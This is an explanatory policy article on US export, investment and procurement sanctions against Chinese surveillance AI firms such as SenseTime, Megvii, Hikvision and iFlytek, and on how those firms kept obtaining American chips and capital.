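# What sanctions on surveillance AI firms reveal about controlling dual-use AI capabilities

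## The companies, the sanctions and what each was meant to stop

Since October 2019 the United States has put China's best-known makers of surveillance cameras and face-recognition software on several blacklists. Together the lists restrict what suppliers may ship to the firms, which of their shares Americans may trade, and what equipment American agencies may buy. The technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or repressive ones. Software that unlocks a phone or admits an employee to an office can also help police pick one face out of a crowd. Washington's main charge is that police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used the firms' products to track and detain Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. Beijing denies the abuses.

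### Seven firms and one technique

SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk became known for face-recognition software. Hikvision and Dahua make cameras and the recorders and software that go with them. The seventh company, iFlytek, specialises in speech products that transcribe, translate and recognise voices. The same export ban can hurt camera makers and software firms at different speeds, because a camera maker needs chips for every unit it ships, while a software firm needs them mostly for training its models and for the servers that run them.

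A face-recognition system finds the face in an image, crops it, and uses a neural network to turn the crop into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. In one-to-one verification, the system compares the new list with a single stored one, such as a phone owner's, and accepts the match if the similarity passes a threshold. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database of many faces to find out who the person is. If two strangers pass the threshold once in a million comparisons, a phone lock is safe enough, but a search through ten million faces returns about ten wrong people. The operator can reduce these errors by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more of the right people. A developer can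 also train a classifier to guess ethnicity from a face, and much of the American case against the software firms concerns this use.

### The Entity List

On 9 October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Twenty were Xinjiang police bodies, including the regional Public Security Bureau and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies: Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin Science and Technology.

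The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave its grounds in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the notice that put the listing into force. It accused the police bodies of "engaging in" activities contrary to American foreign policy and the companies of "enabling" them, and tied both to repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. To list an organisation, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a firm on the list.

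The human-rights grounds were a departure from the earlier cases against the telecoms makers ZTE and Huawei. Those cases rested mainly on threats to American security and on dealings with sanctioned countries such as Iran, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019).

The listing applies to anyone, American or foreign, who supplies an item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover American-made goods anywhere in the world, as well as foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or were made using certain American technology. They don't cover most research and software that anyone can freely download. A listing also doesn't stop Americans from buying a firm's products or shares, which are restricted through other measures.

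Exporters need a licence to supply any such item to the 28 organisations, and for nearly all items the policy is a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Officials decide case by case on eight control categories, mostly detectors for explosives, radiation and chemical or biological agents, with the related software and technology, and on some uncontrolled protective and medical goods. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019), another law firm's alert, gives latex gloves, disinfectant soap and surgical masks as examples of these goods. Exporters cannot use the usual licence exceptions, which let them ship some goods without applying, though shipments already on their way on 9 October could proceed. Processors, image sensors and software development tools would not normally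 fall under any of the case-by-case categories, so the presumption of denial in effect covered everything a surveillance company needs.

Two further rounds followed on the same Xinjiang grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), effective on 5 June 2020, added nine organisations under the same licence policy. They included CloudWalk, four surveillance firms (NetPosa, SenseNets, Intellifusion and IS'Vision), a forensic institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a textile company. The textile company's inclusion fits the new mention of forced labour in the grounds.

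The 2020 notice also corrected the 2019 entry for "Sense Time" to "Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd.", with the brand name as an alias. Hikvision's entry likewise came to name a specific company. The names matter because, as Hogan Lovells had pointed out, a listing does not automatically cover legally separate parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, although exporters must check that an affiliate is not acting as a front. Commerce moved to close this gap only in September 2025, with its Affiliates Rule.

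The Bureau of Industry and Security added fourteen more entities in July 2021 (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2021), including the face-recognition company DeepGlint (ID Tech, *DeepGlint is Latest Chinese Facial Recognition Firm Added to US Blacklist*, 2021). Thirteen received the same licensing policy as the earlier listings, with goods for detecting and treating infectious disease now among the exceptions. Commerce applied a presumption of denial for all goods to the fourteenth, Suzhou Keda, citing its additional relationship with military end-users. The human-rights listings were therefore slightly less strict than the military ones, but only for medical and safety goods.

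All of these are end-user controls, which are restrictions that depend on who receives an item. Item controls depend instead on what is being sold, such as a chip above a set performance level. In 2019 an unlisted Chinese company could order most graphics processors without a licence, while SenseTime's listed company needed one for the same product. A listed company can get around an end-user control by having someone else buy for it. But an item control was hardly an option here, because face recognition requires no component unique to it, and the processors that train it also render video games and run weather models. Restricting that type of processor to keep it from surveillance firms would have kept it from Chinese hospitals as well.

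### The investment ban

The second instrument restricts investment. President Trump's Executive Order 13959 of November 2020 barred Americans from investing in "Communist Chinese military companies". President Biden rewrote it in June 2021 in Executive Order 14032, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (2021), and added surveillance technology as a ground for the ban. The Treasury's resulting investment ban list (formally the NS-CMIC List) covers Chinese companies whose publicly traded securities US persons may not buy or, after a divestment period, sell.

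"US persons" means American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The ban also covers derivatives and funds designed to give exposure to the shares. It took effect on 2 August 2021 for companies in the order's original annex. For companies added later, it takes effect 60 days after the Treasury names them, and investors have 365 days from the naming to sell their holdings.

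The annex to the 2021 executive order listed Hikvision but not Dahua or iFlytek. The White House's *Executive Order Addressing the Threat from Securities Investments that Finance Certain Companies* (2021), a fact sheet issued with the order, listed Hikvision and Huawei under surveillance technology. The US government added SenseTime to the list on 10 December 2021, then CloudWalk, Megvii, Yitu and five other firms, including the drone maker DJI, on 16 December.

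The ban should raise a firm's cost of capital by shrinking the pool of buyers for its shares. It is mild by the standards of financial sanctions. On the day the Treasury named SenseTime, it also froze any American assets of two senior Xinjiang officials and barred Americans from dealing with them. The ban did not freeze SenseTime's assets or restrict its ordinary trade with Americans. It covers only publicly traded securities, so Americans could still buy private stakes in companies that had not yet listed on an exchange.

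The two December announcements contain the most specific accusations in the whole record. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, the charge is that a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen developed programs to determine ethnicity, with a focus on Uyghurs, and advertised in patent applications that they worked on Uyghurs in beards, sunglasses and masks. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* covers the other three:

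- CloudWalk developed software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and to alert the authorities when too many gathered in one place. Under a 2018 agreement, Zimbabwe was to send it images from a surveillance network, so that it could improve its recognition of people by skin pigmentation.
- A company under Megvii customised software for surveillance of minorities, including a program that could recognise a person as Uyghur and send an automatic alarm to the government.
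- Yitu took part in developing face recognition that looked exclusively for Uyghurs, and opened an overseas office to sell to foreign police.

These claims are mostly about what the firms built, and much less about how often police used it or whether the firms were still supplying it in late 2021. The China Project's *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* (2021) noted that the Treasury made no specific allegation of continuing abuse against SenseTime, which had said earlier that it had sold its stake in its Xinjiang security joint venture. In its *Company Statement*, SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and regretted being caught "in the middle of geopolitical tension". The Treasury did not legally need to allege continuing abuse, because the order applies to any company that operates "or has operated" in the surveillance sector, and to its owners. Leaving the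 sector therefore does not by itself remove the ground for listing, although the Treasury may lift the ban if it finds that circumstances have changed.

The measures against SenseTime were also only loosely aligned. The 2020 Entity List entry named a Beijing company, the Treasury's evidence concerned one in Shenzhen, and the investment ban applied to the parent group.

### The Section 1260H list

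The Pentagon keeps a third list, named after Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. At first, Section 1260H only required the Pentagon to publish the list, whereas the older Section 1237 gave the President emergency economic powers over the companies concerned and provided a basis for the investment bans (DLA Piper, 2026). WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* describes the early list as a "name and shame" tool to which Congress later attached real restrictions.

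There are now quite a few. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, set out the main ones:

- Since 17 January 2026 contractors may not use AI products from listed firms in performing Pentagon contracts, unless they obtain a waiver.
- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with listed firms or companies they control.
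- From 30 June 2027 that ban extends to goods and services from other sellers that include a listed firm's products. Kobes and colleagues think it unsettled how far down the supply chain this will reach, while WilmerHale reads the law as exempting components.
- The Pentagon may not contract with companies that share a lobbying firm with a listed one.

A listing binds only the Pentagon and its suppliers, but it serves as a warning to everyone else. Exporters must treat it as a red flag that the customer may be a military end-user, and investors must allow for a higher chance that the Treasury will add the firm to its own list. SenseTime is unlikely to have had much Pentagon business to lose, so the warning probably accounts for most of the listing's effect on it.

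The current Section 1260H list dates from June 2026, after the Pentagon published and withdrew a nearly identical version in February. Cross's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* counts 188 entities on it. They include Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk, but not iFlytek or Megvii. The Pentagon had removed Megvii earlier.

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives reasons that have little to do with those of 2019. It lists Hikvision because the commission that manages China's state-owned assets indirectly owns part of the company, which also has a direct affiliation with the army and holds a government title, "Single Champion", that comes with state support. SenseTime's entry cites an indirect affiliation with the same commission and a tie to the industry ministry. None of the five entries mentions Xinjiang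 or surveillance, so the stated reasons for listing a firm would still apply if it gave up all police work.

### Procurement and equipment bans

The oldest restrictions on the camera makers predate the Xinjiang listings. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act that became law in August 2018 barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua video equipment for security purposes, starting in August 2019. From August 2020 it also barred them from contracting with companies that used such equipment as a substantial part of their own systems. In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission put both firms on its Covered List of equipment judged a security risk. In November 2022 it adopted rules against approving their new models, so any new model that needs approval cannot lawfully be sold in the United States.

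These measures restrict American buyers and importers, which takes customers away from the two firms. They were meant to protect American buildings and networks from spying. They don't stop chips from reaching the firms, which both have their headquarters in Hangzhou. They also leave the face-recognition companies largely unaffected, because software sold on its own needs no equipment approval.

| Firm | Entity List | Investment ban, 2021 | Section 1260H list, June 2026 | Named in Section 889 |
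|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | October 2019 | 10 December | Yes | No |
| Megvii | October 2019 | 16 December | No | No |
| Yitu | October 2019 | 16 December | Yes | No |
| CloudWalk | June 2020 | 16 December | Yes | No |
| Hikvision | October 2019 | 3 June | Yes | Yes |
| Dahua | October 2019 | No | Yes | Yes |
| iFlytek | October 2019 | No | No | No |

### Stated aims and attributed ones

Officials' stated aims were fairly modest. Commerce wrote in 2019 that reviewing exports in advance would help it keep American items out of activities contrary to American foreign policy. When the Treasury named the eight firms in December 2021, it spoke of ensuring that American investors "are not supporting these activities". Both aims were to keep Americans from being complicit, and the government could fully achieve them even if Xinjiang's cameras kept running on parts from elsewhere. The executive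 order of June 2021 went further and called the use of Chinese surveillance technology abroad or for repression a threat to the United States in its own right.

Other sources attributed broader aims to the sanctions. Commerce announced the 2020 round together with military-related listings. Haynes Boone's *BIS Adding 33 Chinese Companies and Institutions to the Entity List* interpreted the round as pressure on Beijing to change its conduct in Xinjiang and stop merging civilian and military industry. VOA's *US Adds 33 Chinese Companies, Institutions to Economic Blacklist* described it as punishment of Beijing. China's foreign ministry, which WilmerHale quotes on the 2026 list, accuses Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to target Chinese businesses.

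The most ambitious aim that commentators have attributed to the sanctions is slowing Chinese AI in general, though the published grounds include nothing about slowing anyone's research. This reading has some support, since the 2019 list included some of China's leading AI companies, came out on the eve of trade talks, and covered all the companies' American inputs, including those for products with no police use. But the list also named twenty police bodies that develop little or no AI, and it left out Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which a campaign against Chinese AI in general would surely have targeted first. The effect on capability is worth measuring whatever the motive was, because a policy can have effects that officials did not announce.

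### Three outcomes, and what would have happened anyway

The sanctions could have changed how good the firms' technology is, how widely they sell it, or how police use it against people. One of these can change without the others. A firm might lose its foreign customers but keep improving its algorithms, or fall behind technically while police keep using the systems they already own. Saying that sanctions "worked" or "failed" therefore means little without specifying the outcome.

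Judging the sanctions also requires an estimate of what would have happened to the firms without them. Nobody can observe that, and comparing the firms before and after the sanctions is a poor substitute. If a listed firm's error rate halved in three years while those of similar unlisted firms fell by three-quarters, the listing may have slowed its progress considerably. Face recognition was improving quickly around the world, so for technical capability the useful comparison is with the rest of the field. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Washington picked these companies partly for their size and close ties to the police, and such companies might have pulled ahead of their rivals, or stalled, without the sanctions.

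The sanctions' effect on market reach is hard to isolate because too much happened at once. The pandemic began within months of the first listing, and Hikvision alone faced a procurement ban, an export listing, an investment ban and an equipment ban within about three years. Lost sales can rarely be traced to one of these measures. Timing and differences between firms can help a little. Dahua, for example, shared Hikvision's export listing and equipment ban but was not covered by the 2021 investment ban.

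The sanctions' effect on abusive use is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how the police behave, and the sanctions fell mostly on their suppliers. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the build-up of cameras, police kiosks and biometric records in Xinjiang began in 2016, three years before the first listing. Equipment already installed needs no export licence. If one vendor withdraws, another Chinese company may take over the contract, and the surveillance would then continue unchanged. If surveillance did decline somewhere, one would still have to rule out that the authorities had finished what they set out to do.

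## How the listed firms kept obtaining American chips

An export ban hurts most when the buyer has no other supplier, and in October 2019 the alternatives depended heavily on the part. The face-recognition companies trained their networks on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and relied on the American company Nvidia for them. Hawkins (2020) reports in *Banned, But Not Broken* that in 2016 SenseTime became the first Asian member of Nvidia's list of leading AI laboratories. Huawei launched a competing chip, the Ascend 910, only in August 2019, and developers switching to it had to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Server processors were hardly easier to replace, since Intel's main competitor, AMD, is also American.

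Camera makers had more choice of suppliers. A network camera needs an image sensor and a processor that compresses the video and, in newer models, analyses it. Hikvision and Dahua bought some of these processors from the American firm Ambarella, but HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, was already a leading supplier, and Sony and several Chinese companies sold suitable sensors. There were fewer options for recorders, which store video on hard disks, because only three companies made these disks in quantity: Seagate and Western Digital, both American, and Toshiba of Japan.

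American processors also reached Chinese police inside complete servers. Hawkins cites a study by IPVM, a surveillance trade publication, that found at least eight projects in which Chinese police sought equipment to detect Uyghurs. Servers of this type use chips from companies such as Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Intel told Hawkins that it doesn't always know what its customers build and was unaware of its partners' involvement in the police projects. End-user controls work only if someone in the supply chain knows who the buyer is, and a chipmaker several steps away may well not know.

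### Stockpiles, resellers and substitutes

The firms had time to prepare, because Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, five months before it listed them. Xu Bing, a SenseTime board member, told Hawkins that the company had been expecting sanctions for some time and held "a sufficient level of hardware reserve", though it declined to say how long the reserve would last. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, believed that some of the other listed companies had also stocked up on graphics processors. Hikvision's inventories rose by about 70%. That figure is stronger evidence than an executive's assurance, but it includes finished cameras and parts from other countries, so it doesn't show how many American chips the company had stockpiled.

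A software firm can rely on stockpiled chips for longer than a camera maker, because it can train on the same processors for years, but it loses access to newer ones. Nvidia introduced the A100, the main processor in the later reports, in May 2020, so no stockpile from before the October 2019 listing could have included it.

Some chip supplies seem to have continued after the listing. Triolo told Hawkins that some listed companies were buying American chips from "unofficial resellers", meaning foreign middlemen. Mark Li, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein Research, said that the ban should in theory have seriously undermined SenseTime's ability to expand, but American suppliers were finding ways to get partly around it. Nvidia and Qualcomm declined to comment. These are informed opinions, and Hawkins documents no particular shipment.

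Some of the trade may have been legal. American export rules covered many foreign-made products only if American content made up at least a quarter of their value. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States but has contractors such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company make them, so a supplier could argue that a product's American share fell below the threshold. Doug Fuller of City University of Hong Kong called this a "very large loophole". Whether a sale broke the law would have depended on how the seller valued the American share, which outsiders couldn't check. It's therefore hard to say how much of what analysts called circumvention was smuggling and how much was trade the rules didn't cover.

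American parts were easiest to replace with Chinese ones in cameras, and some camera makers turned to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip designer. But in 2020 Commerce restricted foreign factories that use American technology from making chips for Huawei, and HiSilicon lost its main manufacturer, TSMC. Those camera makers then needed another supplier, and other Chinese and Taiwanese designers filled much of the gap. This episode suggests that restricting the factories that make chips can do more harm than banning sales of finished chips to one customer, though here too the buyers adapted.

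Domestic replacements for training processors took longer to develop. Matt Sheehan, a writer on US–China technology ties, told Hawkins in 2020 that he wouldn't bet against China developing "good-enough replacements in the medium to long term". In December 2022 Beijing announced $143 billion for its semiconductor industry, then slowed the spending early the next year as Covid-19 resurged, according to the newsletter article *Restricted Chips Slip Through*. By then the listed firms had been under the ban for more than three years, and at least two were reportedly still making an effort to get American hardware.

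### One subsidiary on the list

SenseTime's position was unusual because Commerce reworded its entry in June 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the brand name with the name of one company, Beijing SenseTime, and kept the brand as an alias.

The consequences of the rewording became public in August 2021, when SenseTime filed for a share sale in Hong Kong. Its American lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, had concluded that the restrictions applied to no company in the group except Beijing SenseTime. SenseTime told prospective investors that the sanctions listing "has not had any material adverse impact" on its business. IPVM noticed the passage in the 672-page prospectus and shared it with the news site Axios, which described the rewording as a "subtle tweak" that let the company sidestep the sanctions.

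Lawyers could defend this interpretation, since a listing does not automatically extend to affiliates and an alias is only another name for the listed company. But the bureau had described the change as "adding an additional name". Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* points out that this wording seemed, if anything, to cover more of the group, and that it was unclear whether Commerce had intended SenseTime's interpretation. A Commerce spokesperson neither endorsed nor rejected the company's view when asked by Axios, but referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List" and said that the department continually reviews whether to add other parties.

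Rewording an entry takes a unanimous vote, as removing one does, so no department opposed the change, though they may not all have seen what it would do. The same notice also corrected Hikvision's entry, but it named the group's parent company there and only a subsidiary in SenseTime's entry. A routine correction of names could therefore have left Hikvision's parent company restricted but only one part of SenseTime's group. That seems to me at least as likely as a deliberate concession, though the public record doesn't settle it.

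Beijing SenseTime was also a substantial part of the group. It owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime described as material to its business, according to Axios. Chinascope, summarising IPVM's research, adds that people widely called the whole firm "Beijing SenseTime" before the sanctions, and that more SenseTime employees on LinkedIn worked in Beijing than anywhere else. The ownership chart nevertheless showed the Beijing company as an isolated subsidiary. The copyright notice on the group's main website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021, but named Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day of the filing. Axios could not establish which parts of the business each company ran.

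SenseTime sounded more worried in the *Risk Factors* chapter of its 2021 prospectus. It warned that Beijing SenseTime would lose access to new American technologies, that suppliers might scrutinise the group more closely, and that a listing of the whole group could cause "significant interruptions". It had also introduced export-control checks across the group, including at the companies it considered unrestricted. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't prove that the listing hurt SenseTime. But they are consistent with the firm still being able to buy American technology and being unsure how long that would last.

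Under SenseTime's interpretation, a sister company could buy an American processor for its own use without a licence if no other control applied to the chip. It could not pass the processor to Beijing SenseTime, because the licence requirement also covers transfers inside China and any deal in which the listed company is the end user. Where companies in one group share engineers and data centres, an exporter would struggle to tell which of them was using the hardware.

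### Rented processors

In October 2022 the US government added a control on the chips themselves, restricting sales of Nvidia's A100 and other advanced processors to any customer in China, listed or not. Five months later the Financial Times reported that two of the firms blacklisted in 2019 still had access to restricted American hardware.

Unnamed iFlytek employees told the newspaper that the company trained its models on A100s rented from other firms. They said renting was expensive but workable, and that long-term use was much the same as ownership, according to ForkLog's *Media*, a news summary of the report. iFlytek did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

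The rules governed the supply of goods, software and technology, which left a gap for rented computing power. A company that rents it sends data to somebody else's processors and gets the results back, so the chips never change hands. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, confirms that renting cloud services required no licence at the time, and notes that Commerce had long avoided classifying cloud computing as either a good or a service. It favours licensing by end user as the most practical remedy, but warns that officials would constantly be catching up with companies that change their names.

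The chips may also have entered China legally. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the reporting gave no evidence that iFlytek's cloud provider was outside China. A Chinese provider could have bought its A100s before October 2022, when unlisted companies were still free to order them. AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company founded by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business, had done so, and charged $10 an hour for eight of the chips. If iFlytek's provider had done the same, the Entity List kept iFlytek from owning the chips but did not keep them out of China or stop iFlytek from using them.

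Local governments also helped. A person close to iFlytek told the Financial Times that the restrictions had encouraged state-backed computing centres, which could collect Nvidia chips and rent them to sanctioned companies. An official in Zhejiang province, where Hikvision and Dahua are based, confirmed that authorities and companies there were building centres that would let such firms keep operating.

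How SenseTime obtained its chips is less clear, because summaries of the report differ. ForkLog and *Restricted Chips Slip Through* describe purchases through subsidiaries that were not on the Entity List. CSIS and Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services* describe purchases of banned components through intermediaries. An unlisted subsidiary's purchases for itself might have been lawful, at least for chips outside the October 2022 control, but an intermediary buying for the listed company would have needed a licence. SenseTime replied that it "strictly" complied with domestic and foreign trade rules. Commerce said it "vigorously investigates potential violations" but would not comment on specific allegations.

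### How much got through

This evidence shows that the firms had ways to obtain American computing power, but gives little indication of how much they obtained. The analysts of 2020 gave no quantities, and neither do the summaries of the 2023 report. The largest figure in the record is SenseTime's own. In its 2023 results, the company reported having 45,000 graphics processors in operation, with a total computing power of 12,000 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second).

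That averages about 267 trillion calculations a second per processor. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and Huawei rated its first Ascend 910 at 256 trillion. If SenseTime counted the same way, the average would fit either chip or a mixture of several. Processors "under operation" may also include some that SenseTime ran for other owners. The figure shows that the blacklisting did not leave SenseTime without serious hardware, but it doesn't show how much of that hardware was American or when SenseTime acquired it.

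Almost as little is known about prices. At AI-Galaxy's rate, renting a thousand A100s for thirty days would cost $900,000, but nobody has reported what iFlytek paid or which providers it used. Resellers presumably charged more than Nvidia's ordinary distributors, and that premium would be a good measure of how much the ban hurt.

Delay may have been the ban's most important effect on the firms, but there is no direct evidence about it. Measuring it would require knowing when the firms ordered hardware, when it arrived, and which projects had to wait. The firms' later accuracy results are only an indirect check, because face-recognition models need far less computing power than large language models and a company could keep improving them on older chips. A shortage would have hurt more once SenseTime and iFlytek moved into language models, but by then the October 2022 control also applied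 to them. The reports are good evidence that chips still reached the firms despite the ban, but they give little reason to think the ban did the firms no harm.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

Commerce tried to deal with unlisted subsidiaries in September 2025. Under the Affiliates Rule, any company in which listed entities hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly, automatically faces the same restrictions as its owners. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a company that is 30% owned by one listed firm and 20% by another. Exporters could no longer rely on the names on the list and had to find out who owned their customers.

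The rule works much better against Hikvision than against SenseTime, because it extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, and Hikvision's entry names the parent. If SenseTime's lawyers are right that only the Beijing subsidiary is listed, the rule would cover whatever that subsidiary owns, but not its parent or sister companies. Commerce could have closed this gap, the best known in the 2019 listings, more simply by listing SenseTime's parent.

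The rule lasted six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, a law firm's alert, links the suspension to trade talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in South Korea that autumn. China suspended the restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets that it had announced on 9 October. It was also to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. China dominates the supply of most of these materials, which manufacturers need for products such as magnets, chips and batteries.

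In its Federal Register notice suspending the rule, Commerce estimated that a year without it would spare the department 245 licence applications. This is one of the few official numbers on the subject, and it is small for a rule that applied to the subsidiaries of every company on the Entity List. It may mean that few sales were at stake, or that most exporters would have dropped the customer rather than apply for a licence they expected officials to refuse.

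The truce did not prevent new blacklistings. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its Section 1260H list, and two weeks later China's commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use items to ten American companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the ban a response to the Pentagon's "wrongful act". Most of the ten are defence and drone companies, but they include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. The ban applies to Chinese-origin items supplied from any country, much as the Entity List applies to American goods wherever they are.

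China also restricted 46 American firms from its government procurement, according to Seth (2026) in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*. The response was limited compared with the rare-earth restrictions of the previous October. Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, describes it as a measured step amid otherwise stabilising relations. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes it as largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, but adds that it could raise costs and cause delays for American defence and rare-earth projects.

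The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but in a notice published on 9 November, Commerce extended its suspension until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, Federal Register document 2026-22793). Commerce gave no reason in the notice. China announced matching two-month extensions the same day, after a video call between senior officials the previous Friday. These covered tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 others (Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*).

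Bargaining has so far changed how widely the restrictions apply but left the original listings in place, so sales to Hikvision, SenseTime's Beijing company and the others still require licences. But because the suspension has a published end date, unlisted subsidiaries know how long they have to buy. The firms' reported behaviour before 2019, like that of Chinese cloud companies before October 2022, suggests that some will use the time to stock up. Exporters have to decide whether to keep paying for ownership checks without knowing whether the law will require them in two months.

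One argument for trading controls away is that a restriction gives a government bargaining leverage only if the government is willing to lift it. The Affiliates Rule gave Washington something to offer in return for minerals that American manufacturers badly needed. But Commerce imposed the 2019 listings over the treatment of Uyghurs and other minorities, and China's concessions in return for the rule's suspension concerned minerals and trade, not policing in Xinjiang. Beijing has also learned that pressure on mineral supplies can get an export control suspended.

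*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) reports that China has suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027. The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends seventeen days earlier, so if Commerce lets the rule return, Beijing will still have to decide whether to extend its own suspension.

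## Loss of investors, research partners and patents

Investors, universities and employees can abandon a blacklisted company even where no rule requires them to. The China Project's *‘Apocalyptic’*, from about November 2019, takes its title from how an unnamed Chinese AI executive described the effects of the October listings. According to the article, investors had already become much less willing to fund Chinese start-ups, and American companies were wary even of Chinese firms that might be blacklisted later. Many senior AI staff were leaving the start-ups or preparing to leave.

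The argument was that each loss would cause others. SenseTime's researchers were part of the reason investors valued it highly, and some customers signed contracts mainly to use those researchers as consultants. If the company could no longer expand in the United States or sell shares to the public, its valuation would be harder to justify. It would then have less to offer the researchers, and might lose the contracts that depended on them.

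Pascale Fung, who directed an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, expected much less damage. She told Elegant (2019), in *The Trump Administration Blacklisted Chinese A.I. Startups*, that the blacklisted firms were unlikely to suffer significant long-term financial harm, although the ban was "really bad for their image", and that it would probably hurt American suppliers more.

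Fortune (2019) put SenseTime's valuation at $7.5 billion, Megvii's at $4 billion and Yitu's at $2.4 billion. Hawkins reports that SenseTime's American backers included Fidelity and Qualcomm. Until the Treasury banned American investment in SenseTime in December 2021, American investors who avoided the company did so by choice.

### Megvii's failed flotation and SenseTime's delayed one

Megvii was the most exposed of the three, because it had applied to sell shares in Hong Kong weeks before the blacklisting. It hoped to raise between $500 million and $1 billion by the end of 2019. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks sponsoring the sale, said after the blacklisting that it was "evaluating" its involvement. Megvii said its plans had not changed, but its application lapsed in February 2020. The company applied again in 2021, to Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, and withdrew that application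 in November 2024.

The blacklisting probably contributed to the first failure, given the timing and Goldman's hesitation. But Megvii's reputation had already suffered after Human Rights Watch linked its software to surveillance of Uyghurs in a report that the organization later corrected, and Elegant describes the company as still hurt by the report. The second failure is harder to attribute to the blacklisting, since a Shanghai flotation depends much less on American money. Yitu also withdrew from a planned Shanghai flotation, in 2021, but CloudWalk completed one in May 2022 while on both the Entity List and the investment ban list.

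SenseTime's initial public offering is the clearest case of a sanction disrupting a share sale. The US Treasury put the company on its investment ban list on 10 December 2021, the day SenseTime was due to price its shares, according to Biometric Update's *Megvii, CloudWalk, Yitu to join SenseTime on US investment blacklist*. Three days later SenseTime postponed the offering, which was to raise about $768 million (Lau, 2021, *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*).

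SenseTime tried again a week later with the same number of shares, 1.5 billion, and the same price range of HK$3.85 to HK$3.99, but it changed the mix of buyers. In a Hong Kong flotation, cornerstone investors commit in advance to buying a fixed amount and usually agree not to sell for six months. SenseTime raised their part of the sale from $450 million to about $511 million, or from 58% to 67% of the shares (Reuters, 2021, *SenseTime relaunches $767m HK IPO after US investment ban*). It dropped its overseas cornerstone investors (Wei, 2021, *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*). The nine cornerstone investors in the relaunched sale included the state-backed Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund and Shanghai Xuhui Capital Investment (Lung and Li, 2021, *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*).

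SenseTime sold the shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of the range, and trading began on 30 December. Selling at the top of the range would have raised another HK$210 million, or about $27 million, so relative to that range, the ban cost the company little at the time of the sale. The sale valued SenseTime at roughly $16 billion, more than twice its 2019 valuation.

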